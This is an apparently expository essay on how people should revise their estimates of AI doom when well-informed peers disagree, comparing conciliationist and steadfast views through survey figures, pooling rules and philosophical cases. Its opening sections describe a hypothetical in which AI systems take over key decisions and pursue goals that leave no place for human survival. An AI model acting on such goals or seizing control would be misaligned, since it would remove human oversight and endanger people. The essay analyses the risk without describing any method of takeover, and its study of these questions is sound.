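# Peer Disagreement and AI Doom: Conciliationism versus Steadfastness

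## The dispute over AI doom and the philosophical question it raises

P(doom) is a person's credence (degree of confidence, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Well-informed people hold values of p(doom) from almost 0 to almost 1. This disagreement raises a question that philosophers have long debated: what should you do when someone as able and as well informed as you reaches a different conclusion? Conciliationists think you should move toward the other person's opinion, while defenders of steadfastness think you may sometimes hold your ground.

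### The doom claim

In the AI doom scenario, developers build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, those systems come to make the decisions that matter, and their goals have no place for human survival. The systems need not be malevolent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an early statement of this idea by Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, who thought the more likely danger was a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. On this reasoning, most goals could make use of resources that humans are using.

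The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, turn the claim into a chain of probabilities. They start from transformative AI, meaning machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. Call the probability that it arrives within some chosen period $p_1$. Given arrival, $p_2$ is the probability of a takeover, after which AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. Given a takeover, $p_3$ is the probability that the AI's goals are misaligned, that is, incompatible with long-run human flourishing. There is also a slower route to the same end: an AI may start with good goals that later go wrong, and $p_4$ is the probability that it cannot correct them. Both routes pass through arrival and takeover, so adding them gives

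$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[\, p_3 + (1-p_3)\, p_4 \,\right].$$

Put every term at 0.5 and the result is about 19%.

Under the formula, an estimate above 95% requires near certainty that transformative AI will arrive and take over, and that its goals will be wrong either at once or in time. For an estimate close to zero, strong doubt about arrival or takeover is enough, and milder doubts at several steps multiply to the same result. For example, a 50% chance of arrival and 1% for each of the other three terms give 0.01%. Growiec and Prettner chose this last set of inputs to match one famous skeptic's published figure. They stress that all their inputs are illustrative. As far as they know, nobody has asked the experts for theirs.

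### How far apart people are

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from well-known individuals. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), is at 99.9%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is above 95%. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, is at 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared that award with Bengio, is below 0.01%. (Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner, appears at 10–20% on this list and at 50% in *The three main doctrines*.)

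Some of these estimates are old. Bengio's dates from 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Newer ones appeared in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate along with two higher ones: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

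Famous people with striking estimates are a poor sample of expert opinion, so surveys matter here. The most quoted figure, a median of 5%, comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al. 2025). One question asked part of the sample for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 1,321 people answered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

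Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them presuppose the doomer's point of view. The organisers had approached about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven responded. Grace and colleagues looked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about groups the organisers could identify in advance, but it can't rule out that people who find the whole subject silly stayed away.

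Newer figures of the same kind are scarce. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, said in its *FAQ* of October 2025 that it had repeated the survey in 2024, with results "coming soon". Kauk, looking for a human benchmark in November 2026, still used the 2023 answers. Other large surveys have measured different things. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and the central question, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, was an open one about what worries them most. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People with quite different credences could share that policy preference.

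Estimates differ greatly depending on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered nearly the same question as the 2023 researchers, and their median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band. The study's explanations include self-selection (people who attend an event on AI risk tend to worry about it), a small change in the wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Kauk put the original question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%. Kauk thinks these answers probably reflect training data that includes the expert polls, in which case they would not be 241 independent opinions.

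### When two figures do not conflict

Two people who give different probabilities of AI doom contradict each other only if they are answering the same question, and often they aren't. A useful test is whether one person could consistently hold both estimates.

Estimates of p(doom) can differ because they cover different outcomes or periods. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction. Growiec and Prettner's formula also counts permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Anyone's credence in "extinction or disempowerment" must be at least as high as their credence in extinction alone, so a person can consistently assign 5% to extinction and 30% to extinction or disempowerment. Likewise, their credence in a catastrophe before 2100 must be at least as high as their credence in one before 2030,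 because the longer period includes the shorter one.

An estimate of doom also depends on whether it is conditional on transformative AI (TAI) being built. Growiec and Prettner separate p(doom) from p(doom | TAI), the probability of doom given that TAI arrives. The same beliefs give the person who put every term at 0.5 a p(doom) of about 19% and a p(doom | TAI) of about 38%.

The qualifications also tend to fall off in retelling. Hubinger's remark covered the next decade, which from September 2026 runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes it correctly, then a few paragraphs later describes it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Here are some of the figures with their terms put back:

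| Source of the figure | Figure | Outcome | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Marcus Williams, 2026 | 70% | human extinction | within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | about 50% | human extinction | no period given |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | no period given |
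| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no period given |

Estimates of the risk from AI can differ widely without conflicting if they are for different dates or assume different rates of progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in May and June 2026. The institute asked a panel of experts for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the panel's median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress up to 2030 is rapid, they were 1%, 5% and 10% for the same dates. The highest estimate is 125 times the lowest, though both come from the same panel.

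Lowering the bar for "catastrophe" has an even bigger effect, and the resulting estimates, though alarming, are not estimates of p(doom). The same institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

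Clarifying the terms resolves some of the dispute, but probably not most of it. The 1,321 researchers all read the same wording, and their answers still ranged from 0% to 100%. A few of those gaps may come from respondents assuming different time spans, since the question sets none, but it is hard to explain the gap between LeCun and Yudkowsky that way. On Growiec and Prettner's illustrative inputs for the two, assuming that transformative AI arrives raises LeCun's figure only to about 0.02% and Yudkowsky's to 100%, so nearly all of their disagreement is about what happens after someone builds it.

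Shendruk's more basic objection is that these numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. Growiec and Prettner concede that there are no historical precedents or even close analogies. The objection is fair against anyone who presents a p(doom) as a measurement. But a credence is only a statement of how confident someone is. People who refuse to name a number can still be far more or less confident than others, so the disagreement doesn't depend on percentages.

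### Peers and the restaurant bill

Whether a disagreement should trouble you depends on who disagrees with you. Philosophers have concentrated on disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone you judge, apart from the dispute itself, to be about as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in the *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, write that people usually base this judgment on familiarity with the relevant evidence and arguments and on competence at evaluating them. Peers are roughly equal in both familiarity and competence. Judging competence means considering general ability and the chance that something is impairing it on this occasion.

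Without the words "apart from the dispute itself", Yudkowsky could deny that LeCun is his peer just because LeCun's p(doom) is so low, without knowing anything else about him, and LeCun could do the same in reverse. Peerhood also depends on the question. You might be someone's peer on how neural networks learn but know much less than they do about how governments act under pressure, and an estimate of p(doom) depends on both.

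A simple case in the philosopher David Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* shows what is at stake. Two friends finish a restaurant meal, decide to tip 20% and split the check, and each work out a share in their heads, rounding up to the nearest dollar. They have done this many times, and when their answers differed, a calculator showed each of them right equally often. Neither has any reason to think that one of them is more tired than usual tonight or has drunk more wine. One friend gets $43, and then the other announces $45.

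Christensen concludes that the first friend should become much less confident in $43, ending up not significantly more confident in it than in $45. Even opponents of conciliationism typically concede this. The first friend changes their credences, lowering their confidence in $43 and raising their confidence in $45. This does not mean that the friends should settle on $44, an answer neither of them reached. The difference between adjusting credences and averaging answers is easy to miss with p(doom), where the number in dispute is itself a credence.

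Conciliationism is the family of views on which you must move substantially toward a peer's opinion when the two of you disagree, whether the dispute is large and messy or just about a restaurant bill. Steadfastness is the family of views on which you may sometimes keep your opinion, or most of it. Christensen and Lackey point out that most philosophers in the field favour conciliatory responses in some cases and steadfast ones in others. According to Christensen, the theoretical split is over whether you may use your own reasoning about the disputed matter when you assess the other person's opinion.

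The two friends can check their answer on a phone. Nobody can check p(doom) that way, and there is no record of past AI takeovers with which to compare forecasters. But people do know that others who have thought hard about the subject reached different estimates. Someone at 95% would have to drop 90 percentage points to reach the researchers' 2023 median of 5%. Reaching it from 0.01% takes a rise of less than five points, but that multiplies the original credence by 500. Does the spread of expert opinion require someone with a very high or very low p(doom) to change it, and if so, by how much?

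## Conciliationism: moving toward those who disagree

Conciliationists think the spread of opinion on AI doom requires people to change their credences if they regard some of those who disagree with them as peers. It is harder to say how far they must move. On the philosopher Adam Elga's version, the equal weight view, you may not favour your own assessment over a peer's just because it is yours, or even because it is correct.

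### Elga's rule

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, takes for granted that you already have some opinion of the other person's judgment, and asks what to do with it. When you find out that the two of you disagree, your probability that you are right should equal your prior probability that you would be right, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Write $R$ for "I am right" and $C$ for those circumstances:

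$$P_{\text{new}}(R) = P_{\text{prior}}(R \mid C).$$

The right-hand side is 50% for a peer in ordinary circumstances, because that is what counting someone as a peer means. It is lower if you think the other person is a better judge than you, and higher if you think they are a worse one.

Elga uses "prior" for the opinion that remains when you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question and what you know of the other person's. It doesn't have to come earlier in time, since you may have made up your mind about the question years before you met them. Similarly, someone who knows Jennifer Lopez both from the tabloids and from meeting her can sensibly say how trustworthy she seems, setting aside what they read in the tabloids.

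The circumstances can include how much coffee each of you drank, or how confident each of you felt. Suppose you thought beforehand that if you and a friend disagreed in very hot weather, your friend would be wrong 80% of the time. Then if you do disagree in a heatwave, you should be 80% confident that you are right. The circumstances can't include the details of the argument that led you to your answer, because to judge how likely that argument is to be correct, you would have to think through the disputed question again.

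Elga's rule also applies to AI risk, though he was not writing about it. Someone with a p(doom) of 95% whose colleague is at 0.1% should ask which of them they would have expected to be right, knowing only that they would disagree and what training, reading and habits of mind each had. The answer can't rest on "I understand why AI systems are hard to control and she doesn't", because that is what the two of them disagree about.

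### The horse races

Elga's main argument for the rule starts with a case in which you and a friend watch a long series of races between two horses. You think the two of you are equally good at seeing which horse won, and nobody tells you the official results. Afterwards you compare notes and find that you disagree about some of the races.

Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed. After 20 disagreements, treating the races as independent, you should be about 95% confident that you got more of them right than your friend did. After 100, you should be almost certain. You would have concluded that you are the better judge without checking a single result. Elga finds this absurd, and any figure above 50% leads to the same conclusion given enough disagreements. A figure below 50% is no better, since you would conclude that your friend is the better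 judge.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. It is like testing your colour vision by looking at a red wall, judging that it is red, and counting that as evidence that your colour vision is good. The inference is illegitimate even if your eyesight is excellent, and Elga says the same about the races. You may have judged them far more accurately than your friend did, but comparing your two lists gives you no evidence of that.

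With p(doom), everyone is at the racetrack without the results. Someone who has argued with fifty skeptics and found all fifty unconvincing has not thereby caught fifty people making mistakes, and the same goes for a skeptic who has argued with fifty doomers. Anyone who claims to be the better judge needs evidence from somewhere else, such as forecasts about AI that have already come due. (Elga does think that people with deeply different outlooks, such as opponents in the abortion debate, often don't count each other as peers to begin with.)

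### The Independence principle

Christensen calls the general principle behind such arguments Independence. It says that when you assess another person's belief to decide whether to change your own, you must not rely on the reasoning behind your initial belief. He wants to rule out dismissing someone's disagreement on the grounds that you are right and she must therefore be wrong. Someone who knew little about a field could use that reasoning to dismiss every expert in it.

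Conciliationism still allows many other ways of dismissing people. Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, imagines that you are at a contest for young musicians and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion, because your belief that parents overrate their children doesn't depend on your view of the two performances. Similarly, someone worried about AI might discount a low p(doom) from an executive who profits from selling AI, and a skeptic might discount a high one from someone who raises money by warning about it. Both should check whether people on their own side have similar motives.

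Independence removes your own argument from the assessment, leaving more general information about the other person's knowledge, ability and care. This doesn't by itself require you to change your mind. But if that information gives you strong reason to think they are as likely to be right as you are, nothing is left that favours your answer, and your confidence should fall. Christensen insists on strong reason and doesn't assume by default that other people are as likely to be right as he is. He doesn't think he should become less confident in evolution just because close to half of Americans reject it. Some of them put ancient texts above scientific evidence, so he shares too little with them to have grounds for thinking them reliable on human origins.

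Most public controversies set groups against groups, and Christensen thinks this strengthens the case for conciliation. If one friend gives a bizarre answer, you can suspect that they are drunk or joking, since you know that you aren't. It's much harder to believe this of everyone on the other side and nobody on yours. In philosophy, his main example, the people who agree with him on one question often disagree with him on the next, so he can't easily believe that he belongs to an unusually clever or honest subgroup. Following the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, he also takes persistent disagreement as a sign that a field's methods don't reliably lead to the truth. These points apply to AI without much adjustment, except for the one about subgroups, which is less secure because people who agree on one question about AI may also agree on the next.

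Conciliationism is uncomfortable for people who have studied the objections to their views carefully. John Stuart Mill thought that someone who had sought out and answered every objection had earned the right to be confident. Christensen describes his own position on a technical question about rational belief, where he has read the other side, published arguments and replied to critics. Mill would let him be more confident because of this work. By Christensen's own principle, he should probably suspend judgment, because opponents he respects have been just as diligent. Someone who has spent twenty years answering objections to the case for AI doom is in a similar position, and so is a skeptic who has spent as long answering those who make that case. Defenders of steadfastness think a principle with these consequences is too demanding.

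### How far to move

"Equal weight" sounds as if it should settle what your new credence is, but it doesn't. To get a number you need a pooling rule, a formula that combines several people's credences into one. Reasonable-looking rules give very different results:

| Credences in AI doom | Pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 0.1% | simple average | 47.6% |
| 95% and 0.1% | geometric mean of the odds | 12.1% |
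| 95% and 0.1% | average weighted 80:20 toward the first | 76% |
| one person at 95%, nine at 5% | simple average | 14% |
| one person at 95%, nine at 5% | geometric mean of the odds | 8.7% |
| one person at 95%, nine at 5% | median | 5% |

The simple average makes sense if you think that each of the two figures is equally likely to be the one the evidence supports. The 80:20 average suits someone who regards the other person as a much worse judge, so it isn't a way of treating a peer. For the geometric mean, turn each credence into odds. A credence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Multiply the odds together and take the square root:

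$$\sqrt{\frac{19}{1} \times \frac{1}{999}} \approx 0.138, \qquad \frac{0.138}{1 + 0.138} \approx 12.1\%.$$

The geometric mean is much more sensitive than the simple average to credences near 0% or 100%. If the skeptic's credence drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, the simple average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls from 12.1% to 4.2%. Errors near 100% matter just as much. Geoffrey Hinton once put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, corrects this, calling so high a figure "an insane degree of confidence". Pooling 99.999% with 0.1% gives a simple average of about 50%, close to what it was before, but raises the geometric mean from 12.1% to 90.9%. The geometric mean is also undefined when some people say 0% and others 100%, as respondents to the 2023 survey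 of AI researchers did.

Conciliation means moving toward your peers, which isn't always toward 50%. The lone doomer among nine people at 5% ends up somewhere between 5% and 14%. A lone skeptic at 5% among nine people at 95% would end up between 86% and 95%. But Christensen has an example in which conciliation moves you away from a peer's number. You are 92% confident of something, having lowered your credence a little because you know you make mistakes. Then you learn that a peer has independently reached 91%. This is good evidence that you didn't make a mistake, so you should go above 92%.

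Elga says that the equal weight view "does not in general call for simply averaging" two people's probabilities. Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, thinks that Elga is still committed to averaging whenever the two are peers on the question, and that the result then depends on whether they average before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose two peers are wondering whether a coin is fair or always lands heads. One is 80% confident that it always lands heads, and the other is 20% confident. If they average first, they get 50%, and seeing the coin land heads then raises this to 66.7%. If they see the coin land heads first, their credences rise to 88.9% and 33.3%, which average to 61.1%. They have the same information in both cases, so it is hard to see why the order should matter.

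Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, found the same clash and a stranger one. Their example is abstract, but their numbers fit a dispute about an AI treaty. Ann thinks that a treaty is 30% likely. Her p(doom) is 40%, or 33% if there is a treaty. Bob thinks that a treaty is 80% likely, and his p(doom) is 70%, or 69% if there is a treaty. Both expect a treaty to make doom less likely. But if we average their probabilities for each combination of treaty and doom, the resulting p(doom) is 55%, or 59% if there is a treaty. Doom is now more likely with a treaty, which neither of them believed before the averaging. This happens because Bob is both more pessimistic and more confident that there will be a treaty, so supposing that there is one shifts the average toward his view.

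Jehle and Fitelson conclude that exact averaging is untenable for anyone who wants to obey the usual rules of probability. Approximate averaging is still possible, but in this example at least one of the new credences must differ from the midpoint by more than six percentage points. They also show that peers can't always reach exact agreement while making equal-sized concessions.

The geometric mean of the odds avoids Wilson's problem. In the coin example it gives 66.7% in either order. But it can give inconsistent results when doom comes in more than one form. Suppose one person assigns 60% to extinction and 30% to permanent disempowerment without extinction, while another assigns 1% to each. Pooling their odds for each outcome separately gives about 11% for extinction and 6% for disempowerment, so the probability of one or the other should be about 17%. Pooling their odds for "one or the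 other" directly gives 30%.

None of this refutes Elga's rule as he wrote it. He gives a version for credences in a footnote: your new probability for the claim should equal your prior probability for it, given how you and the other person came to evaluate it. As Wilson observes, taken alone this just tells you to update on new evidence in the standard way, which gives the same answer in any order. But the rule no longer supplies a number. To get one, you would need to know how often AI dooms a civilisation when one careful person puts the chance at 95% and another puts it at 0.1%. Weather forecasters' records can be used to estimate frequencies of this type. There are no such records for p(doom), so any pooling rule substitutes for information that nobody has.

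### Ninety-nine peers

If one peer counts as much as you do, then 99 peers should count 99 times as much. Elga raises this as an objection to his own view, since it seems wrong that your careful thinking should count for only a hundredth of the total, but he accepts the result. If you get one answer to an arithmetic problem and 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you all get another, you should become extremely confident that they are right.

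He appeals to reasoning usually credited to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each of 99 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if 98 of them copy the remaining one, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, even though all 99 agree. Elga notes that a full account would have to allow for how independently your peers reached their conclusions, but he leaves this out for simplicity.

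Conciliationists have to consider whether people formed their opinions about AI doom independently. A median estimate of 5% among 1,321 researchers could reflect 1,321 separate assessments, or a much smaller number that the rest picked up from colleagues and the news. High estimates have the same problem, because people who worry about AI often read the same few authors. Kauk's 241 language models are probably an extreme case. A copied opinion can still be useful evidence, since people may copy whoever has the best record, but we can't learn much from how many people hold an opinion until we know how they came to hold it.

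### Two credences for one person

Greg Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, defended a strong form of conciliationism in 2017 under the name of epistemic modesty. He holds that on almost any question, your own conviction should count for no more than a peer's and for less than an expert's. If Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, an equally good judge, is 40% confident, an outsider who knew only this would settle on 60%. Lewis thinks that Adam and Beatrice should do the same. Adam's reasons have already gone into his 80%, so using them again after averaging would count them twice. Steadfast philosophers reply that Adam and Beatrice have seen the tree and the outsider hasn't. Lewis also concedes that few epistemologists accept a view as strong as his, which is a problem for a view that recommends deferring to experts.

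Another difficulty is deciding whose opinion counts. Lewis notes that in the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said it was. A modest person had to know which group to ask. With p(doom), it matters whether you ask people who build AI systems, people who study how to control them, or people with good forecasting records.

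Modesty can also lead people to count the same opinion twice. Suppose Adam's credence is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%, but she defers partly to Adam and announces 60%. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, averages that with the two numbers he hears and gets 60%. If he had used everyone's original view, he would have got 53%. He has counted Adam's opinion both directly and as part of Beatrice's. Lewis's solution is to keep two credences. Your credence by your own lights is what you would think if you ignored other people's opinions, and your all-things-considered credence is what you think after allowing for them. It is better to tell other people the first and act on the second. This lets someone go on developing an unpopular argument while accepting that it is probably wrong.

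Hinton has adjusted his p(doom) toward the estimates of people who disagree with him. In a 2024 question-and-answer session with the AI evaluation group METR, he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He said that allowing for the opinions of everybody he knows gives something like 10 to 20%. That explains why some lists have him at 50% and others at 10–20%. He tends to give the lower figure in public, and he gave it again to CBS News for the risk that AI takes over, as reported in TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever about the future*.

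This is a large concession from someone with Hinton's standing. He gave no formula, but its size can be roughly estimated. Suppose that his own figure is exactly 50% and that the people he had in mind average 5%, like the median researcher in the 2023 survey. A weighted average comes to 10% if he gives his own view a ninth of the weight, and 20% if he gives it a third. Either way, he gives the others' combined views more weight than his own. Whether he should depends partly on who they are, and a person's acquaintances are not a random sample of the field.

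Most published values of p(doom) are not labeled as independent or all-things-considered credences. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Hinton's figure of more than 50% and correctly describe it as his "independent personal assessment", but they leave out his 10–20% figure. The higher number is the right one for pooling opinions, since the lower one already includes other people's views, but it is the wrong one for learning what Hinton believes all things considered. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to study the arguments on both sides and judge for themselves, and to treat explanations of why experts disagree as "an afterthought". A conciliationist would also have readers study the arguments, but would then ask them to consider how many equally careful people had done the same and reached a different conclusion.

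## Steadfastness: when holding your ground can be rational

A conciliationist treats two disagreeing peers alike, even if only one of them judged the evidence correctly. Defenders of steadfastness think that judging the evidence correctly should count for something. They disagree about how much, and Thomas Kelly of Princeton, one of the most influential of them, has changed his mind about this.

### From right reasons to total evidence

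In 2005 Kelly defended the right-reasons view, on which the peer who judged the original evidence correctly may keep their view and the other should adopt it. His main reason was that a peer's opinion adds nothing if you already have all the evidence behind it. Counting both the evidence and an opinion formed from it would count the same evidence twice.

Five years later, Kelly rejected this view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* because of cases like the following. A mathematician working alone proves a famous conjecture, recognises that her proof is sound, and becomes practically certain of the result. Her colleagues then study the proof carefully and independently, and one after another they say that it fails, until the whole profession has rejected it. They are all wrong, but Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain. And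 if the whole profession's dissent should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should already have lowered it a little. People can judge evidence correctly without being certain that they have, and a peer's dissent is a reason for doubt. Philosophers call such dissent higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence.

Kelly's later position, the total evidence view, is that your credence should fit the original evidence and the fact of the disagreement taken together. In his main numerical example, two peers have the same substantial body of evidence about a hypothesis. One gives it 80% and the other gives it 20%, so the equal weight view implies that both should move to 50%. Kelly then adds that 20% was the reasonable response to the evidence, and that the person at 80% badly overestimated how strongly it supported the hypothesis. Once they learn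 each other's opinions, both have those opinions as evidence in addition to the original evidence. The two opinions are about equally strong evidence in opposite directions, but the original evidence still points against the hypothesis, so the total evidence does too.

Kelly argues that evenly balanced opinions are themselves a reason to be unsure, so they shift the reasonable credence from 20% toward 50% rather than cancelling out. He thinks it falls somewhere between the two but has no formula for where. If it were 30%, the person who judged the evidence correctly would move ten points, from 20%, and the other would move fifty, from 80%.

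Kelly objects that, on the equal weight view, the original evidence no longer matters once people have formed opinions about it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, it is now reasonable for them to average their credences and settle on 80%, though neither had good reason to hold a credence near that before they met. If Kelly is right, two people who have both overestimated the danger from AI, or both underestimated it, can't make their estimates reasonable just by comparing them.

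How much the original evidence counts depends on how strong it is and on whether people still have it. If your friend works out that each share of a dinner bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can ignore his answer. At the other extreme, two people add ten three-digit numbers in their heads as someone reads them out, and get 5,863 and 5,883. Neither remembers the numbers, so they have only the two answers to go on, and even Kelly thinks they should be equally confident in each. Some estimates of p(doom) are probably like this. Unlike someone who can lay out every step of the argument, a person whose 30% is an overall impression from ten years of half-forgotten reading has little evidence to weigh against a peer's different impression.

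### Experts on both sides

Each additional peer adds to the evidence from opinion, while the original evidence stays the same. Kelly says that with enough independent peers, opinion swamps everything else, and his view gives practically the same answers as the equal weight view. If a vast number of peers divided evenly, they should all suspend judgment, even if the original evidence favoured one side.

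He doesn't conclude that we should be agnostic about every controversy, because real opinions are seldom independent. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that almost everyone of his generation who had studied philosophy at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it, and he couldn't believe this was an accident.

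The dispute over AI doom has experts on both sides, and many of them have influenced one another. Someone applying Kelly's view would therefore discount the number of experts on each side and give the arguments more weight than a conciliationist would. But those arguments would have to be very strong to justify keeping a credence near 95% or 0.01% despite the remaining disagreement, and nobody on either side has anything like the mathematician's proof.

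### Each side thinks it is right

The total evidence view favours whoever judged the evidence correctly. Suppose one person has a p(doom) of 95%, a peer is at 1%, and they have read the same arguments. If those arguments support 95%, the first person can stay fairly high and the second should raise their estimate a lot. If they support 1%, the reverse is true. If they support 20%, neither opinion was reasonable. Both people can accept this view and still each think they are the one entitled to hold their ground.

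Kelly assumes for the sake of argument that a body of evidence always supports exactly one credence, though he doesn't believe it. If a range of responses is reasonable, two people whose credences differ slightly could both keep them. That range might include both 10% and 15%, but only a remarkably permissive standard would allow both 0.01% and 95%.

A conciliationist can object that Kelly's view gives no usable guidance. If our thermometers give different readings, you aren't entitled to trust yours unless you can tell that it is accurate, even if it works perfectly and mine is broken. Kelly replies that peers who have discussed their evidence and reasoning are more like people who have looked inside both thermometers. Someone who correctly recognises what the evidence supports is typically better justified in thinking so than someone who gets it wrong, even if both feel equally sure. He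 admits that nothing alerts people when they misjudge evidence, but he doubts that any plausible account of rational belief can provide such a warning.

That is a good answer to what makes a belief reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether their own belief is reasonable. The equal weight view helps more with this, though to apply it you have to decide who your peers are, and you can get that wrong too.

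### Objections to Independence

Kelly agrees with Elga that you can't conclude you are the better judge merely by counting disagreements, but thinks you can sometimes tell from how the other person argues. He imagines someone who seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar, then spends the rest of the term defending their views with flimsy arguments and weak replies. By the end you may reasonably stop regarding them as a peer, provided that the arguments really were flimsy and you weren't just too dogmatic to appreciate them.

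Kelly argues that forbidding this has odd results. Elga lets you decline to count a friend as a peer on abortion if the two of you disagree about many surrounding moral questions. If you discover those disagreements first, your friend never becomes your peer, and you can keep your views. But if you first discover how much you agree on, your friend becomes a peer whom you can't later demote, and you have to give way, even though you end up with the same information in both cases.

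Demoting the seminar member violates the Independence principle, since your low opinion of them relies on your own reasoning about the disputed questions. Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, thinks the principle is false. In his example, you live in an apartment where the previous tenant, Adams, still gets mail. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, concludes that Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do, and Lord finds it absurd that you shouldn't use this knowledge to assess her opinion. A defender of Independence can say that you may dismiss her opinion because you have more evidence. Lord replies that if you can cite having more evidence, you can surely cite the evidence itself.

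Restricting Independence to peers would exclude Priscilla, who isn't your peer, but the principle would then no longer explain why a beginner is wrong to dismiss a field's experts because they disagree with him. That explanation was the main reason for accepting Independence. Lord also thinks the principle fails among peers. Suppose your roommate, who signed the same lease and has seen the same rooms, believes that Adams lives with you. Christensen would have you suspect that your roommate is drunk or joking, but Lord thinks you can dismiss the belief without wondering whether he is. Lord adds that this refutes only the attempt to derive conciliationism from Independence, not conciliationism itself.

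In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) tries to repair the principle. In an example adapted from Kelly, a magazine editor announces that the Black Death never happened, and his colleague Rory wants to reply that it obviously did. Justin suggests that Rory needs to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement directly calls into question, not everything relevant she knows.

This narrower rule probably makes little difference to p(doom). If a peer doubts that advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own, you can still rely on what you both accept about chips and data centres, but those shared beliefs don't explain why your estimates differ. Lord's mail case is more useful, since each side may know things the other doesn't. But they can usually share what they know, and they often still disagree afterwards.

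### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism, so conciliationists seem bound to lose confidence in it. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, imagines Connie, who is 99% confident in conciliationism until she talks to Steadman, a peer who is equally confident in steadfastness. Following conciliationism, she drops to about 50%. But she is now split between conciliationism, which puts her at 50%, and steadfastness, which would have kept her at 99%, so perhaps she should compromise on 75%. She then trusts conciliationism more, which brings her back down to about 62%, and so on. Matt Weiner found that her confidence can settle at about two-thirds. Christensen still thinks something is wrong, because the more likely Connie thinks conciliationism is, the more this reasoning lowers her confidence in it.

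A more serious charge is that conciliationism gives contradictory advice. Christensen's example is a technical thesis about justification, but p(doom) works too. Suppose someone's own estimate is 90%, and they lower it to 52% to account for their peers' estimates. They then learn that many experts on disagreement reject conciliationism and, being conciliatory, they begin to doubt it. This gives them less reason to defer to others about AI, so their p(doom) should go back above 52%. But 52% was the conciliatory answer, so following conciliationism has led them to violate it.

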